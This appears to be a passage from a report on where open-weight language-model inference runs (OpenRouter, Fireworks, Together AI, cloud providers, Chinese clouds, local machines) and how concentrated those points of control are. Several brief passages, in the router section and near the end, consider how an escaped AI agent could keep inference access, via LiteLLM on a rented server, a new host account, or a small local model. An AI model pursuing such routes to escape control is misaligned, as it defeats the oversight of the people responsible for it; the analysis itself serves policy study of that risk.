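A closed model is much easier to withdraw than an open-weight one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and within four days Vercel's customers were sending it 22 requests for every 100 they sent to the older Opus 4.8. After a US export-control directive took effect on 12 June, Anthropic suspended access, and the model stayed offline until July. Anthropic's decision alone was enough to remove it from Vercel's gateway. To withdraw DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash from routers, a government would have to stop OpenRouter, Vercel, Opper and every other router from offering it, and its hosts could still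 serve direct customers.

### Are routers a point of control?

Routing is arguably concentrated because OpenRouter handles many times the tokens of the only other router with a published total. It now also routes language-model requests for Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models. An outage or refusal at OpenRouter would cut customers off from many hosts that were still willing to serve them. Sacra's *AI Routing Is a Trust Product* stresses that a router also holds customers' prompts, code and keys, so it can see everything that passes through it and break every application that depends on it.

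Customers who leave a router also lose some of its information about hosts. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, describes running a messaging assistant that has handled 18 million messages, about a third of them on open models through OpenRouter. On 7 September, OpenRouter's comparison of 32 hosts of the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash showed DeepSeek scoring 81 percent on a tool-use test, most others between 70 and 78 percent, and DigitalOcean 58 percent. A developer who had to find a new host quickly without such a comparison could easily pick one that made the product noticeably worse.

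Those who think routers are easily replaced point out that a router needs no specialised machines for running models and that its basic functions are widely available. Sacra's *Routing Commoditized by Cloud and Open Source* notes that LiteLLM provides load balancing, logging and fallbacks, and that Microsoft's Azure includes a router in its AI service. Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a guide for technology managers, profiles 56 routers and gateways. Not all of them could replace OpenRouter, since some exist to control a company's internal use of models and others offer few open-weight models.

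Routers also accept similar requests. OpenRouter, Hugging Face and the makers of several programs for running models support Open Responses, a common request format. Willison says this was the standardisation effort they had most wanted in the field. *ADR-0010* documents one small software project's move from Vercel to OpenRouter. The developers replaced their access key and changed the connector in their code. OpenRouter's own connector clashed with a newer version of their software, so they used a general one that works with any service in OpenAI's format. They moved to get a wider choice of models, not because they had been refused service.

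OpenRouter's share is a fair measure of the routed traffic that would stop in the first minutes after it refused service. A developer with a spare account elsewhere could restore service almost at once, while a company that has to approve each new supplier might need weeks. If OpenRouter closed to everyone, millions of users would open accounts with the same hosts at once, and the hosts' limits on new customers could delay them more than changing software would.

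A single refused customer would not face that queue. An escaped agent that lost its OpenRouter account could install LiteLLM on a rented server if it could open and pay for an account with at least one host.

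## What Fireworks, Together AI and other hosts report about their own volume

The only public figures for direct traffic come from the hosts' own announcements. In July 2026, Fireworks AI's *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR* put the company's volume at more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Six weeks later, Vantage counted 18.4 trillion tokens for all of OpenRouter's hosts, of which Fireworks, one of the smaller hosts there, had only 50 billion. If the announcement is even roughly right, Fireworks' total volume was more than twice OpenRouter's.

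### How Fireworks reached 40 trillion tokens a day

Fireworks and its executives have released enough figures to trace its growth over two years. Bordeaux (2026) gives the earliest in *Fireworks AI*, a company profile, and the news site AlgeriaTech gives the one from the October 2025 funding round. The next two come from Lin Qiao, the chief executive. She gave one in a conference talk that Daytona wrote up and the other in an interview relayed in TelecomLive's *As AI industry booms, Lin Qiao, CEO of $4 billion startup*. The investment firm Activant Capital quotes 25 trillion, and PulseAugur's *Fireworks AI claims to be largest inference provider outside major labs* reproduces a company post giving 30 trillion.

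| Date | Tokens per day | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | over 140 billion | Bordeaux |
| October 2025 | over 10 trillion | AlgeriaTech |
| Early 2026 | over 13 trillion | Daytona |
| Spring 2026 | 15 trillion | TelecomLive |
| Undated | 25 trillion | Activant Capital |
| May 2026 | 30 trillion | PulseAugur |
| July 2026 | over 40 trillion | Fireworks AI |

Fireworks AI's volume grew fourfold between October 2025 and July 2026, doubling about every four and a half months. The company's press release, *Fireworks Raises a $1.5 Billion Series D* (2026), describes a smaller rise since the previous round, from 15 trillion to more than 40 trillion. But Qiao gave the 15 trillion figure in the spring, months after that round, so Fireworks seems to have understated its growth by taking the starting point from the wrong month.

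Activant Capital published the figure of 25 trillion tokens a day for Fireworks in August 2026, when it was already out of date, and called it roughly nine times OpenRouter's volume. That implies about 2.8 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, far below Vantage's count for the same month. Based on newer figures for both companies, Fireworks handled a little over twice as many tokens as OpenRouter in August. OpenRouter grew to 30 trillion a day by late November, so the gap may have narrowed since, depending on how much Fireworks grew in the autumn.

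In the May post, Fireworks called itself the largest inference provider outside the frontier labs' own services. That would put it ahead of the big clouds, but the figures they publish can't be used to compare open-weight inference.

### Together AI, DeepInfra and Baseten

Together AI's traffic grew from roughly 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months, according to company figures that Constellation Research reported in August. The later figure is about 13.3 trillion a day, a third of Fireworks' volume. That figure is consistent with the 300 trillion a month in PulseAugur's *Together AI scales inference to 300T tokens per month*, which summarises a company post from May.

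The starting figure of 30 billion tokens a month, from which Together AI measured its growth, is much harder to believe. Tunguz (2025), in *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, noted in September 2025 that the company's chief executive had just put its volume at 2 trillion tokens a day. That is 60 trillion a month, or 2,000 times the starting figure. The lower number may cover only one of the company's products, or someone may have written "billion" for "trillion", though even 30 trillion would be half the September figure. Measured from September, Together AI's volume grew less than sevenfold in eleven months, which is still fast but far below the 13,000-fold rise in the company's own comparison.

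In May, DeepInfra (2026) announced a volume of nearly five trillion tokens a week, or about 0.7 trillion a day. Kanapin (2026) adds that this was 25 times its volume at an earlier funding round, which implies about 0.2 trillion a week at that time. The May figure is now out of date. On 27 November, OpenRouter alone sent DeepInfra 2.7 trillion tokens, more than half the weekly volume announced in May.

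Baseten raised $1.5 billion in June, about as much as Fireworks did a month later. On the August day, it received only 12 billion tokens from OpenRouter, for which Vantage estimates it billed $22,200, or about $8 million a year at that rate. Investors would be unlikely to invest $1.5 billion in a business that small, so nearly all of Baseten's business must come from elsewhere.

The same probably holds for Modal, which received 55.6 billion tokens from OpenRouter that day. At that rate, Modal would take 18 days to serve a trillion tokens from OpenRouter. *How to serve trillions of tokens for trillion-parameter coding agents* (Cai, Frye and colleagues, 2026) describes how Modal handles work on a much larger scale.

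### What OpenRouter sent the same hosts

For three hosts there is both a stated total and a count of what OpenRouter sent them on 26 August. Together AI's monthly figure needs dividing by 30 and DeepInfra's weekly figure by 7. The shares for Fireworks and Together AI are then

50.3 billion / 40,000 billion ≈ 0.13 percent

163.8 billion / 13,300 billion ≈ 1.2 percent.

| Host | Stated total per day | From OpenRouter, 26 August | OpenRouter's part |
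|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | over 40 trillion (July) | 50.3 billion | 0.13% |
| Together AI | over 13.3 trillion (August) | 163.8 billion | 1.2% |
| DeepInfra | about 0.7 trillion (May) | 527.7 billion | 74% or less |

DeepInfra was the largest of the three hosts on OpenRouter and Fireworks the smallest, but the order is reversed by the volumes the hosts themselves report. Router rankings are therefore almost useless for judging the size of the largest independent hosts. A regulator who picked companies from OpenRouter's list would approach DeepInfra long before Fireworks.

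Even if the hosts exaggerated their totals, the rankings would still be unreliable. Fireworks' true total would have to be about 0.5 trillion tokens a day, one-eightieth of what it reported, for OpenRouter to account for even a tenth of its traffic. OpenRouter's 74 percent share of DeepInfra's traffic is less certain, because DeepInfra's total had probably grown between May and August. But that total would have had to grow sixtyfold in under four months for OpenRouter's share to be as small as it was at Together AI.

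Part of the difference comes from price. In October, Fireworks charged 30 cents per million new input tokens for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, while DeepInfra charged 14 cents. If both hosts were healthy, OpenRouter's default draw would send Fireworks (14/30)², or 22 percent, as many first attempts as DeepInfra. The kind of customer matters too. Activant Capital describes OpenRouter's users as mostly startups and early experiments, while Fireworks sells to companies such as Uber, Samsung and Verizon.

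### Models that belong to one customer

Most of what Fireworks runs could not appear in OpenRouter's public listings. Fireworks AI stated in July that more than 95 percent of its tokens came from models specialised on customers' own data. To make such a model, a company continues training an open-weight model on, for example, its own code or support calls. No other host has the resulting weights.

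Training can change all the parameters or leave them alone and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The usual kind is called LoRA, for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model uses a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. Training sets r × (d + k) numbers instead of d × k. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, that is about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1 percent. A host can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply a different adapter to each request. Cresta, which makes software for call centres, runs thousands of adapters on one base model at Fireworks, according to Bordeaux.

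The 95 percent figure for the specialised share is in some doubt because Yem, one of Fireworks' investors, put it at 65 percent in *Fireworks Lights the Fuse on Open Models* on the day of the announcement. One of the two figures may be a typing error. The 95 percent is better supported because Fireworks AI repeated it in its press release, but neither of the company's announcements defines how much a customer must change a model before it counts as specialised.

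The number of tokens Fireworks served from standard models depends heavily on which percentage is used. At 95 percent, it was about 2 trillion a day, and OpenRouter supplied 2.5 percent of those. At 65 percent, it was 14 trillion a day, and OpenRouter supplied 0.4 percent.

A customer who uses standard weights can easily leave a host, because other hosts already run the same model. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* says that a customer who keeps each layer of the software independent can even switch to a different open model in minutes.

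A customer with a tuned model has more to do when a host refuses a request. No router can send the request elsewhere, because no other host has the weights. The customer needs a copy of them and a host that supports the same base model and accepts uploads. If training changed the whole model, the new host may have to reserve machines for this one customer, whereas many customers share the cost of keeping a popular standard model ready. The customer also has to check that the model still answers as well as before, since hosts differ in precision and software. Cresta would have to move thousands of adapters along with the rules for choosing among them. Bordeaux expects customers to find it harder to leave Fireworks as it takes over more of this work.

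Customers can prepare for this. WorkOS's *The AI factory for open models* (2026) quotes Rob Ferguson of Fireworks as saying that customers can download the weights of their own model. Adapters are small enough to copy quickly, and a company with its own engineers could load them on rented machines. Even Yem, an investor, calls switching "a quick decision" for a company that both trains and runs its model on Fireworks.

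According to Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026), an intruder used internal Fireworks credentials in October to reach settings inside a limited number of customers' evaluation jobs. A spare copy is worth having because a company that wanted to leave after such an incident would depend on what it had already downloaded and tested.

Tuned models therefore make a general shutdown of a large host more disruptive for its ordinary customers, but not for an escaped AI agent, which can use standard weights.

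### What a stated token may include

Fireworks did not explain in July whether its total includes cached input. Because agents resend their full session at every turn, as Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads* notes, this can change the figure several times over. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. Over 20 turns the host receives

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens,

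although the session contains only 40,000 tokens of distinct text. A host that counts everything it receives reports more than ten times as much as one that counts only new text.

Together AI's traffic on OpenRouter gives one example of how tokens divide among cached input, new input and output. For the September version of V4.1 Flash on 27 November, Vantage estimates that 97.7 percent of the company's tokens were input and 84.5 percent of that input came from the cache. Cached text therefore made up about 83 percent of the total (0.977 × 0.845). If Together AI's whole stated volume had the same mix and included cached text, only about 2.3 trillion of its 13.3 trillion daily tokens would be output or new input.

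The range is wider for Fireworks. Its 40 trillion tokens would contain about 7 trillion new ones if it had the same mix of cached and new tokens as Together AI, and about 1.1 trillion if it had the mix that Vantage found at DeepSeek, where more than 97 percent of all tokens were cached. *Own your specialized intelligence*, Fireworks AI's home page in November, advertises cache rates of up to 99.6 percent, which is a best case.

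An older figure suggests that long agent sessions did not always dominate. Early in 2026 Qiao gave the Daytona audience a rate of 180,000 requests a second along with the 13 trillion tokens a day. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the average request had

13 trillion / (180,000 × 86,400) ≈ 840 tokens.

That is about the length of a short chat message with instructions, or a small edit to a file. Requests from a coding agent that resends its history are far longer. If 180,000 was a peak rather than an average, requests were longer than this calculation suggests. The mix of requests may also have changed as volume tripled by July.

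Cached text affects the comparison with OpenRouter less, because OpenRouter's counts also include it. If the hosts' reported totals exclude cached text, adding it would make them even larger relative to what OpenRouter sent them.

Some tokens may also appear in two companies' totals. *Fireworks*, by Dholakia, Feinstein and Bondy, reports that Microsoft sells Fireworks' service inside its own AI platform, so both companies could count requests made through that platform.

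### Lambert's assessment

Nathan Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard on the use of open models, sorts the evidence into noisy platform metrics, marketing figures from startups, and imperfect public evaluations. In a November note, he called all measurements of adoption imprecise but still used Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI as the main gauges of demand, because they depend on open models more directly than the big clouds do. Their published volumes show nearly exponential growth. Lambert suspects that Amazon and Microsoft also serve a lot of open-weight traffic, but he has not seen them break down usage by type of model.

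The note also shows that even recent announcements can be hard to interpret. At its first conference, on 3 November, Fireworks said it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customised models. Lambert took this to be only one part of the company's traffic, thought that part had more than doubled since the summer, and expected the total to be well above 100 trillion tokens a day.

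That estimate does not fit the July figures. If 95 percent of the traffic was still customised, 40 trillion customised tokens would mean a total of only about 42 trillion. If the total was 100 trillion, only 40 percent was customised. The claimed doubling does not fit the July figures either. It implies that customised traffic was below about 20 trillion tokens in the summer, but the July announcement implies 38 trillion, and even Yem's 65 percent gives 26 trillion. Fireworks may have changed its definition of a customised model, or the conference speaker may have repeated the July total, perhaps as a minimum. The safe reading is that Fireworks served at least 40 trillion tokens a day in both months, but how much it grew in between is unknown.

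### What revenue adds

Revenue is a useful check because cached tokens are cheap and free ones bring in nothing. In July Fireworks passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Spread over 40 trillion tokens a day, that is

$1 billion / 365 / 40 million ≈ $0.07 per million tokens.

The average for inference alone is probably below 7 cents, since Fireworks also charges for training. It later listed V4.1 Flash at 30 cents for new input and $1.20 for output. If all its traffic had been that model at those prices, with Together AI's split between input and output, about 88 percent of the input would have had to come from the cache to average 7 cents. The actual share could be much lower, because many of Fireworks' customers use smaller, cheaper models and some pay for machine time instead of tokens. Either way, 7 cents is a plausible price for the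 volume Fireworks claims.

Revenue also supports the claim of rapid growth. In October 2025 the company had annualized revenue of about $280 million and served 10 trillion tokens a day, which works out to nearly 8 cents per million tokens. Revenue then grew about 3.6-fold while tokens grew fourfold. If most of the new volume had been free use or cached text that earned almost nothing, revenue per token would have fallen much further.

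OpenRouter accounts for a somewhat larger share of these hosts' revenue than of their tokens. Vantage estimates that Fireworks billed $212,200 through OpenRouter on the August day and Together AI $378,100. At that rate, the yearly totals would be $77 million and $138 million. *Inference is Accelerating* (Vickery and Sarracino, 2026) reports that Together AI, like Fireworks, has passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, so OpenRouter would account for about 8 percent of revenue at Fireworks and 14 percent at Together AI. Both shares are probably too high, because Vantage's total for all hosts is nearly twice what OpenRouter's own income suggests.

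The two hosts also look much closer in size by revenue. Fireworks claims three times as many tokens as Together AI, but both had passed the same revenue mark by August. By the same calculation, Together AI earns about 21 cents per million tokens. Its customers may use larger models or less cached text, but the company also earns money from renting out clusters of processors, which is separate from the tokens it serves. Without separate figures for inference, it is impossible to tell from revenue how much larger Fireworks is. Fireworks' latest public revenue figure was still the one from July in late October, when investors were discussing a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion for the company.

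## Large clouds and self-run copies, where little is published

Fireworks and Together AI announce how many tokens they serve, but an unknown share of open-weight use, possibly more than half, runs on Amazon, Microsoft and Google services, on Chinese clouds, and on machines that users control. Public figures for these are incomplete, and hardly any separate open-weight models from closed ones.

### The large American clouds

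Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell inference alongside the machines and storage that many companies already rent from them. They offer both open-weight models and closed ones, which they sell under contract with the makers. Demirer and colleagues report that Microsoft's service, Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry), offered models from Meta, DeepSeek and other open-weight makers alongside those of OpenAI and xAI. Google was among the 29 hosts that OpenRouter listed for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in November. Lambert suspects that Microsoft and Amazon, whose service is called Bedrock, both serve a lot of open-weight traffic, but neither company seems to publish figures that could be used to check this.

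Google's earnings reports give two token totals, one for its whole platform and one for API use (requests from customers' own programs). Both include its closed Gemini models, so the totals would not reveal even a large open-weight business on Google's cloud.

For Microsoft, Demirer and colleagues cite a public total of 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025. That is

100 trillion / 91 days ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens a day.

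Fireworks reported about nine times as much in October of that year. Azure's open-weight traffic must have been much smaller still. Demirer and colleagues, who had usage records for individual companies on Azure from July 2023 to June 2025, describe OpenAI's models as the only widely used ones there. They do not give the open-weight share, but if it was a tenth, which seems high, Azure served about 0.11 trillion open-weight tokens a day.

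These records end nine months before open-weight models began rising rapidly on OpenRouter in March 2026, so they are a poor guide to Azure today. There seem to be no newer records; the abstract of the 2026 journal version by Demirer and colleagues mentions only OpenRouter data.

The Azure records are more useful for showing how established companies behave. In mid-2023, more than three-quarters of the companies used a single model in a given month, and two years later slightly more than half still did. Most of those with several models sent over 90 percent of their usage to one of them, though a substantial share gave a second model at least 15 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most companies were trying out other models rather than relying on them. Such a company would have to test a substitute before moving its work, whereas many OpenRouter customers already switch models from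 week to week. But the records count models, not hosts, so they can't show how many of these companies also had an account with another cloud.

### China's domestic market

China has better figures, mainly because the research firm IDC counts tokens there. The Chinese industry calls the sale of inference "model as a service", or MaaS. Lu, a research director at IDC, says the firm counts the tokens companies use when they call models through a public cloud.

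| Period | Tokens (trillions) | Average per day (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 114 | 0.3 |
| First half of 2025 | 536.7 | 3.0 |
| All of 2025 | 1,944 | 5.3 |
| First half of 2026 | 2,857.9 | 15.8 |

The figures for the two full years come from Lu, those for the first half of 2025 from Yicai Global (2025), and those for the first half of 2026 from TMTPost's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. In the spring, IDC forecast 40,000 trillion tokens for all of 2026. The second half would have to be 13 times as large as the first to reach that total, so the forecast looks far too high.

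Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, sold almost half of all tokens in 2025, and Alibaba Cloud sold more than a quarter.

| Company | Share of tokens, first half of 2025 | Share of tokens, 2025 | Share of language-model revenue, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano Engine | 49% | 49.5% | 10.2% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 27% | 28% | 46.6% |
| Baidu | 17% | third place | fourth place |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not stated | below fifth place | 10.6% |
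| SiliconFlow | not stated | fourth place | below sixth place |

The revenue shares come from 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. Tencent was outside the top five in 2025 by both tokens and revenue, and Lu mentions it only among other companies worth watching. Tencent's platform passed 5 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, equal to a third of IDC's daily average for the whole market in that half-year. Either Tencent had grown very quickly or it counts tokens that IDC leaves out.

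For the first half of 2025 the three known token shares give an HHI of

49² + 27² + 17² = 3,419,

and the remaining 7 percent adds at most 49 points. The effective number is therefore 2.9 companies, compared with about 15 hosts of open-weight models on OpenRouter in August 2026. For language-model revenue in the first half of 2026, the three known shares contribute 2,388 points. Nobody in the remaining 32.6 percent had more than Volcano's 10.2 percent, so the index was below about 2,720 and the effective number was around four. Both results are far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

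The two columns measure different things, so Volcano's drop from half of the tokens to a tenth of the revenue is not evidence of a collapse. On 29 October Volcano and Alibaba each announced that the same IDC report had ranked it first. Volcano had 45.1 percent of revenue from models of every kind, including those that generate video, while Alibaba led in language models alone. TMTPost estimates that video accounted for a third of the market's revenue but only 3 or 4 percent of its tokens, and that Volcano earned 89 percent of its revenue outside language models. Volcano's price per token was also below the industry average in 2025, according to Cheng in *How ByteDance’s Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China’s MaaS market*.

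IDC switched its headline shares from tokens to revenue in its 2026 report, so the token shares for 2025 seem to be the latest public ones. Volcano's current share of text traffic could be well above or below half.

### Open and closed models on Chinese clouds

None of these figures separates open-weight models from closed ones. Volcano's own language models, the Doubao family, are closed, but a cloud provider can sell DeepSeek's models alongside its own, as Tencent does. TMTPost reports that Alibaba's managers told investors in May that the great majority of revenue on its model platform came from its own models. Alibaba publishes the weights of only some of its models, so this doesn't show how much of the revenue came from open-weight ones.

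Based on the revenue shares, open-weight models could have accounted for between 11 and 90 percent of language-model revenue in the first half of 2026, depending on what Alibaba, Baidu and the smaller companies sold. This range assumes that Zhipu sold only open-weight models and Volcano only closed ones.

The independent hosts are a better sign of demand for other makers' models. SiliconFlow ranked fourth by tokens in 2025, ahead of the cloud business of China Mobile, the country's largest phone company. 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026) ranks another independent host, PPIO, sixth by language-model revenue in the first half of 2026. The note, which 金融界 labels as AI-written, gives PPIO's volume as more than 3.4 trillion tokens a day at the end of September. If that is right, PPIO served about six times as many tokens a day as OpenRouter sent to its largest independent host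 on the August day.

How much a cloud's refusal of service would affect customers depends on the missing split between open-weight and closed models. In 2025 Volcano and Alibaba together carried 77.5 percent of the tokens in IDC's count. Volcano customers who used DeepSeek's weights could have switched to SiliconFlow for the same model, but those who used Doubao could not.

### Why Western routers miss most of it

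IDC's count covers only a small part of the tokens that Chinese models process. TechNode puts the national total at more than 500 trillion a day as of June 2026, and IDC's daily average for the first half of 2026 was 3 percent of that. Usage was probably higher in June than in January, but growth within six months cannot explain a gap that large.

Most of the gap probably comes from companies' use of their own models. Cheng notes that IDC leaves out ByteDance's apps, such as the Doubao chatbot, and the models inside its other businesses, such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. ByteDance's total had passed 100 trillion tokens a day by March, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026). The head of Volcano Engine said in TMTPost's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* that the Doubao model alone reached 180 trillion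 a day in June. If the national total counts the same tokens, Doubao accounted for more than a third of it, and all of that was closed-model traffic.

None of this traffic passes through a router. When someone asks the Doubao chatbot a question, the app sends it to ByteDance's own model on machines that ByteDance controls. A Chinese manufacturer with a contract at Alibaba Cloud sends its requests directly to Alibaba Cloud. Lu adds that companies in China need a model they can legally use there and whose output meets Chinese content rules, which is another reason to buy from a domestic cloud.

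OpenRouter handled 30 trillion tokens a day worldwide in late November, 6 percent of China's June total. The August estimate covered eleven Chinese hosts, not including Volcano Engine, and counted only what they sold through an American router. Their ranking within China could be entirely different.

IDC may also count tokens differently from OpenRouter. TMTPost calculates that customers paid about 2.6 yuan per million tokens in the first half of 2026, excluding video. At the exchange rate CnTechPost used in March, that is 38 cents, more than five times what Fireworks earned per million tokens in July. Chinese inference is generally cheaper than that. Tencent's Hy4 flash, for example, costs less than one cent per million tokens in the agent mix. A likely explanation is that IDC counts little or no cached text, which would make its totals far too small to compare directly with OpenRouter's.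 Lu does not mention caching when describing the method.

### Private copies inside companies

Many Chinese government bodies and state-linked companies buy private deployments instead of running models on public clouds. In a private deployment, a supplier installs a model on machines the customer controls. Lu names public administration, finance and energy as the main fields and data security as the main reason. IDC named Baidu, SenseTime and the AI arm of China Telecom among the leading suppliers in 2025.

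This market is less concentrated than the public clouds because, according to Lu, its customers buy region by region and industry by industry. CnTechPost's *IDC expects China's token consumption to surge 20-fold in 2026* (2026) calls it "far more fragmented". Those descriptions refer to suppliers' income from software and licences, because IDC publishes no token count for private deployments. An installed model can keep running after its supplier stops selling.

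Companies elsewhere run open-weight models privately too. They download the weights, load them into a program such as the open-source vLLM, and connect their own applications to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, note that many commercial hosts also build on vLLM, so a company that leaves a host does not have to write its own software to run the models. The company can own its machines or rent them by the hour. If it rents, the machines' owner can still end the rental, but it bills for machine time and does not need to count tokens or know which model is running.

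Nagle and Yue tried to work out how important open models are to the AI economy but could not measure this private use. They call it "nearly impossible" to count open-model use completely, since no central point records what people run on their own machines. They used OpenRouter instead, and estimated that it carried just under 1 percent of the language-model inference market in 2025.

Other figures in their study suggest that even 1 percent is too high when measured by spending. They estimate that OpenRouter's customers could have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025 by switching from closed models to cheaper open ones that scored better. Those savings equal 57 to 80 percent of what customers spent there, so total spending was about $182 million. They also give three estimates of the whole market, based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Google's token volumes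 and OpenAI's estimated income.

| Basis of the estimate | Whole market, 2025 | OpenRouter's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures' survey | $35.1 billion | 0.5% |
| Google's token volumes | $42.7 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's API revenue | $60.4 billion | 0.3% |

OpenRouter's token volume grew 29-fold in the year to November 2026, so its share is probably larger now. The old figure still shows how little of the market researchers were observing when they drew their first conclusions about open models from OpenRouter. Customers elsewhere choose different models, so multiplying OpenRouter's open-weight traffic by a hundred would not give a reliable world total.

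Besides local use, the study excludes subscription chatbots, image and video models, and any model that a customer has trained further. That last exclusion would remove most of Fireworks' traffic.

Surveys cannot easily fill the gap. Menlo's measures API spending, and a company that runs its own copy pays for processors, electricity and engineers instead of tokens, so it could process trillions of tokens without adding to the total. Other surveys cover motives. In IDC's survey of Chinese companies, the five factors that most affected adoption were, in order, performance, security and legal compliance, the quality of answers, availability on an AI platform, and cost. That security ranked above cost fits with the demand for private copies, even where a public cloud is cheaper, but the ranking doesn't show how many tokens those copies process.

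### Why a download is not a measure of use

Download counts are the most obvious substitute for usage data, since nearly everyone who runs a model gets it from somewhere public, but they don't show how much each downloaded copy is used. A host might download a popular model once, copy it to a thousand machines and serve a trillion tokens a day. A developer's automatic test might download a small model every time it runs and produce only a few sentences, yet at hundreds of runs a day it would have hundreds of times as many downloads as the host.

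Download counts include people who try a model briefly and then stop using it, and leave out those who get a copy from a colleague or as part of another program.

Downloads can still show which models people are interested in, or which kinds of machine they own. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, an August 2026 study, uses downloads of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, to estimate what hardware people have. The program comes in separate versions for different processors. Versions for Nvidia chips made up 24.3 percent of downloads, followed by Apple with 8.7 percent, Huawei with 6.3, AMD with 5.5 and Intel with 4.5. The study calls these counts an imperfect proxy, but they suggest that people run models locally on a wider range of hardware than is used in data centres, where Nvidia has 80 to 90 percent of AI chip revenue.

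### Small models on personal computers

The same study explains why a home computer can run a model at all. To write one token, the computer has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor, and on many machines this takes longer than the arithmetic. Storing each parameter in fewer bits therefore saves time as well as space. A model with 7 billion parameters at four bits each takes up 3.5 gigabytes, which fits into an ordinary laptop. If the laptop's memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the upper limit is

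50 / 3.5 ≈ 14 tokens a second,

somewhat faster than most people read. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, at about 276 gigabytes, would not fit.

Aubakirova and Midha's *State of AI* found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on OpenRouter, while those with 15 to 70 billion were gaining. Mozilla.ai, a company set up by the Mozilla Foundation, argues in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* that OpenRouter's data give a false picture of small models, because the smallest models are the ones people can run without a host. It thinks they are probably common in narrow jobs that would not reach OpenRouter, such as translating text on a phone, summarising documents or processing data that should stay on site.

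Mozilla.ai is right that OpenRouter's figures must understate small models relative to large ones, because almost nobody can run the large ones at home. A fall in small models' share on OpenRouter could mean that their users had moved to their own computers, but it could equally mean that they had switched to bigger models as prices fell. Mozilla.ai has no numbers to show which happened. It also has a commercial interest in the argument, since the post ends by recommending its own product for tracking local use.

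A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. Suppose ten million computers each wrote 14 tokens a second for an hour a day. Together they would write

14 × 3,600 × 10 million ≈ 0.5 trillion tokens a day.

OpenRouter handled 30 trillion tokens a day in late November. If all its traffic had the same mix as DeepSeek's, 1.4 percent of that, or about 0.4 trillion, was newly written text. Ten million home users would then produce more text than all of OpenRouter's customers, and a hundred thousand would produce about one percent as much. Nobody has published a count that would rule out either number of home users.

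For a study of refusals, the kind of task matters as well as the volume of use. No host can cut off a small model running on a laptop, and an escaped AI agent could use one. But such a model is much weaker than the large ones that handle most of OpenRouter's traffic, and a long agent session would be very slow at 14 tokens a second.

### Who supplies the software for local use

People who run a model at home don't need a host, but they still need a program, a model file the program can read, and a chip it supports. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* examines who controls these. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on llama.cpp, so its maintainers' decisions affect many people who have never heard of it. The researchers collected all 7,681 changes that the maintainers had accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, sorted them by the part of the program they affected,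 and looked up each contributor's employer. They also read company announcements and contributors' blogs to understand why firms took part.

Individuals without company backing made about 65 percent of the changes to the project in the first few quarters, but only about 30 percent by 2026. Companies and the project's core team made the rest. Chip makers were especially active because every chip needs its own code. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the code for Nvidia's chips, but by 2026 they made about half of the changes to Vulkan, the part meant to work on chips from any maker. One of their additions relied on a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has.

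Among the 69 model families with at least five changes each, the median model maker wrote none of the changes to the code that runs its own models, and makers wrote 6.7 percent overall. The core team wrote about a third, and contributors with no known employer wrote most of another third. Whether a new model works on home computers soon after its release therefore depends heavily on a small group of maintainers.

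In February 2026, llama.cpp's core developers joined Hugging Face as full-time employees. Its staff had already added the script that converts models from Hugging Face's site to llama.cpp's format, and a function that loads them directly. A typical home user may now find a model on Hugging Face, convert it with a Hugging Face script and run it with llama.cpp. The researchers argue that local computing has moved control to these suppliers instead of removing it.

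That conclusion needs some qualification. Counts of accepted changes measure work and, as the researchers acknowledge, do not directly measure adoption, revenue or strategic importance. The study doesn't show Hugging Face refusing a model or a user. llama.cpp also keeps its MIT licence, so anyone who dislikes a decision can copy the code and develop it separately, though they would need to find maintainers.

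Hugging Face and the core team also have less control than a host, which can stop a customer's next request. They could delay support for a new model, but copies already on people's machines would keep working.

### What each group publishes

| Group | Known | Estimated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Azure processed 100 trillion tokens in the second quarter of 2025, with OpenAI's models the only widely used ones | A major open-weight footprint at Amazon and Microsoft (Lambert) | Open-weight tokens at any of the three in 2026 |
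| Chinese public clouds | 2,858 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026; Volcano 49.5% and Alibaba 28% of tokens in 2025 | Open-weight models had 11 to 90% of language-model revenue | Current token shares, open-weight tokens and the treatment of cached text |
| Chinese companies' own apps | Doubao at 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026 | Most of a national total above 500 trillion a day | The open-weight part |
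| Private deployments in China | The leading suppliers, with less concentration than in public clouds | None | Tokens, and which models customers run |
| Companies' own or rented machines elsewhere | The weights and the software are freely available | None | The number of copies and their tokens |
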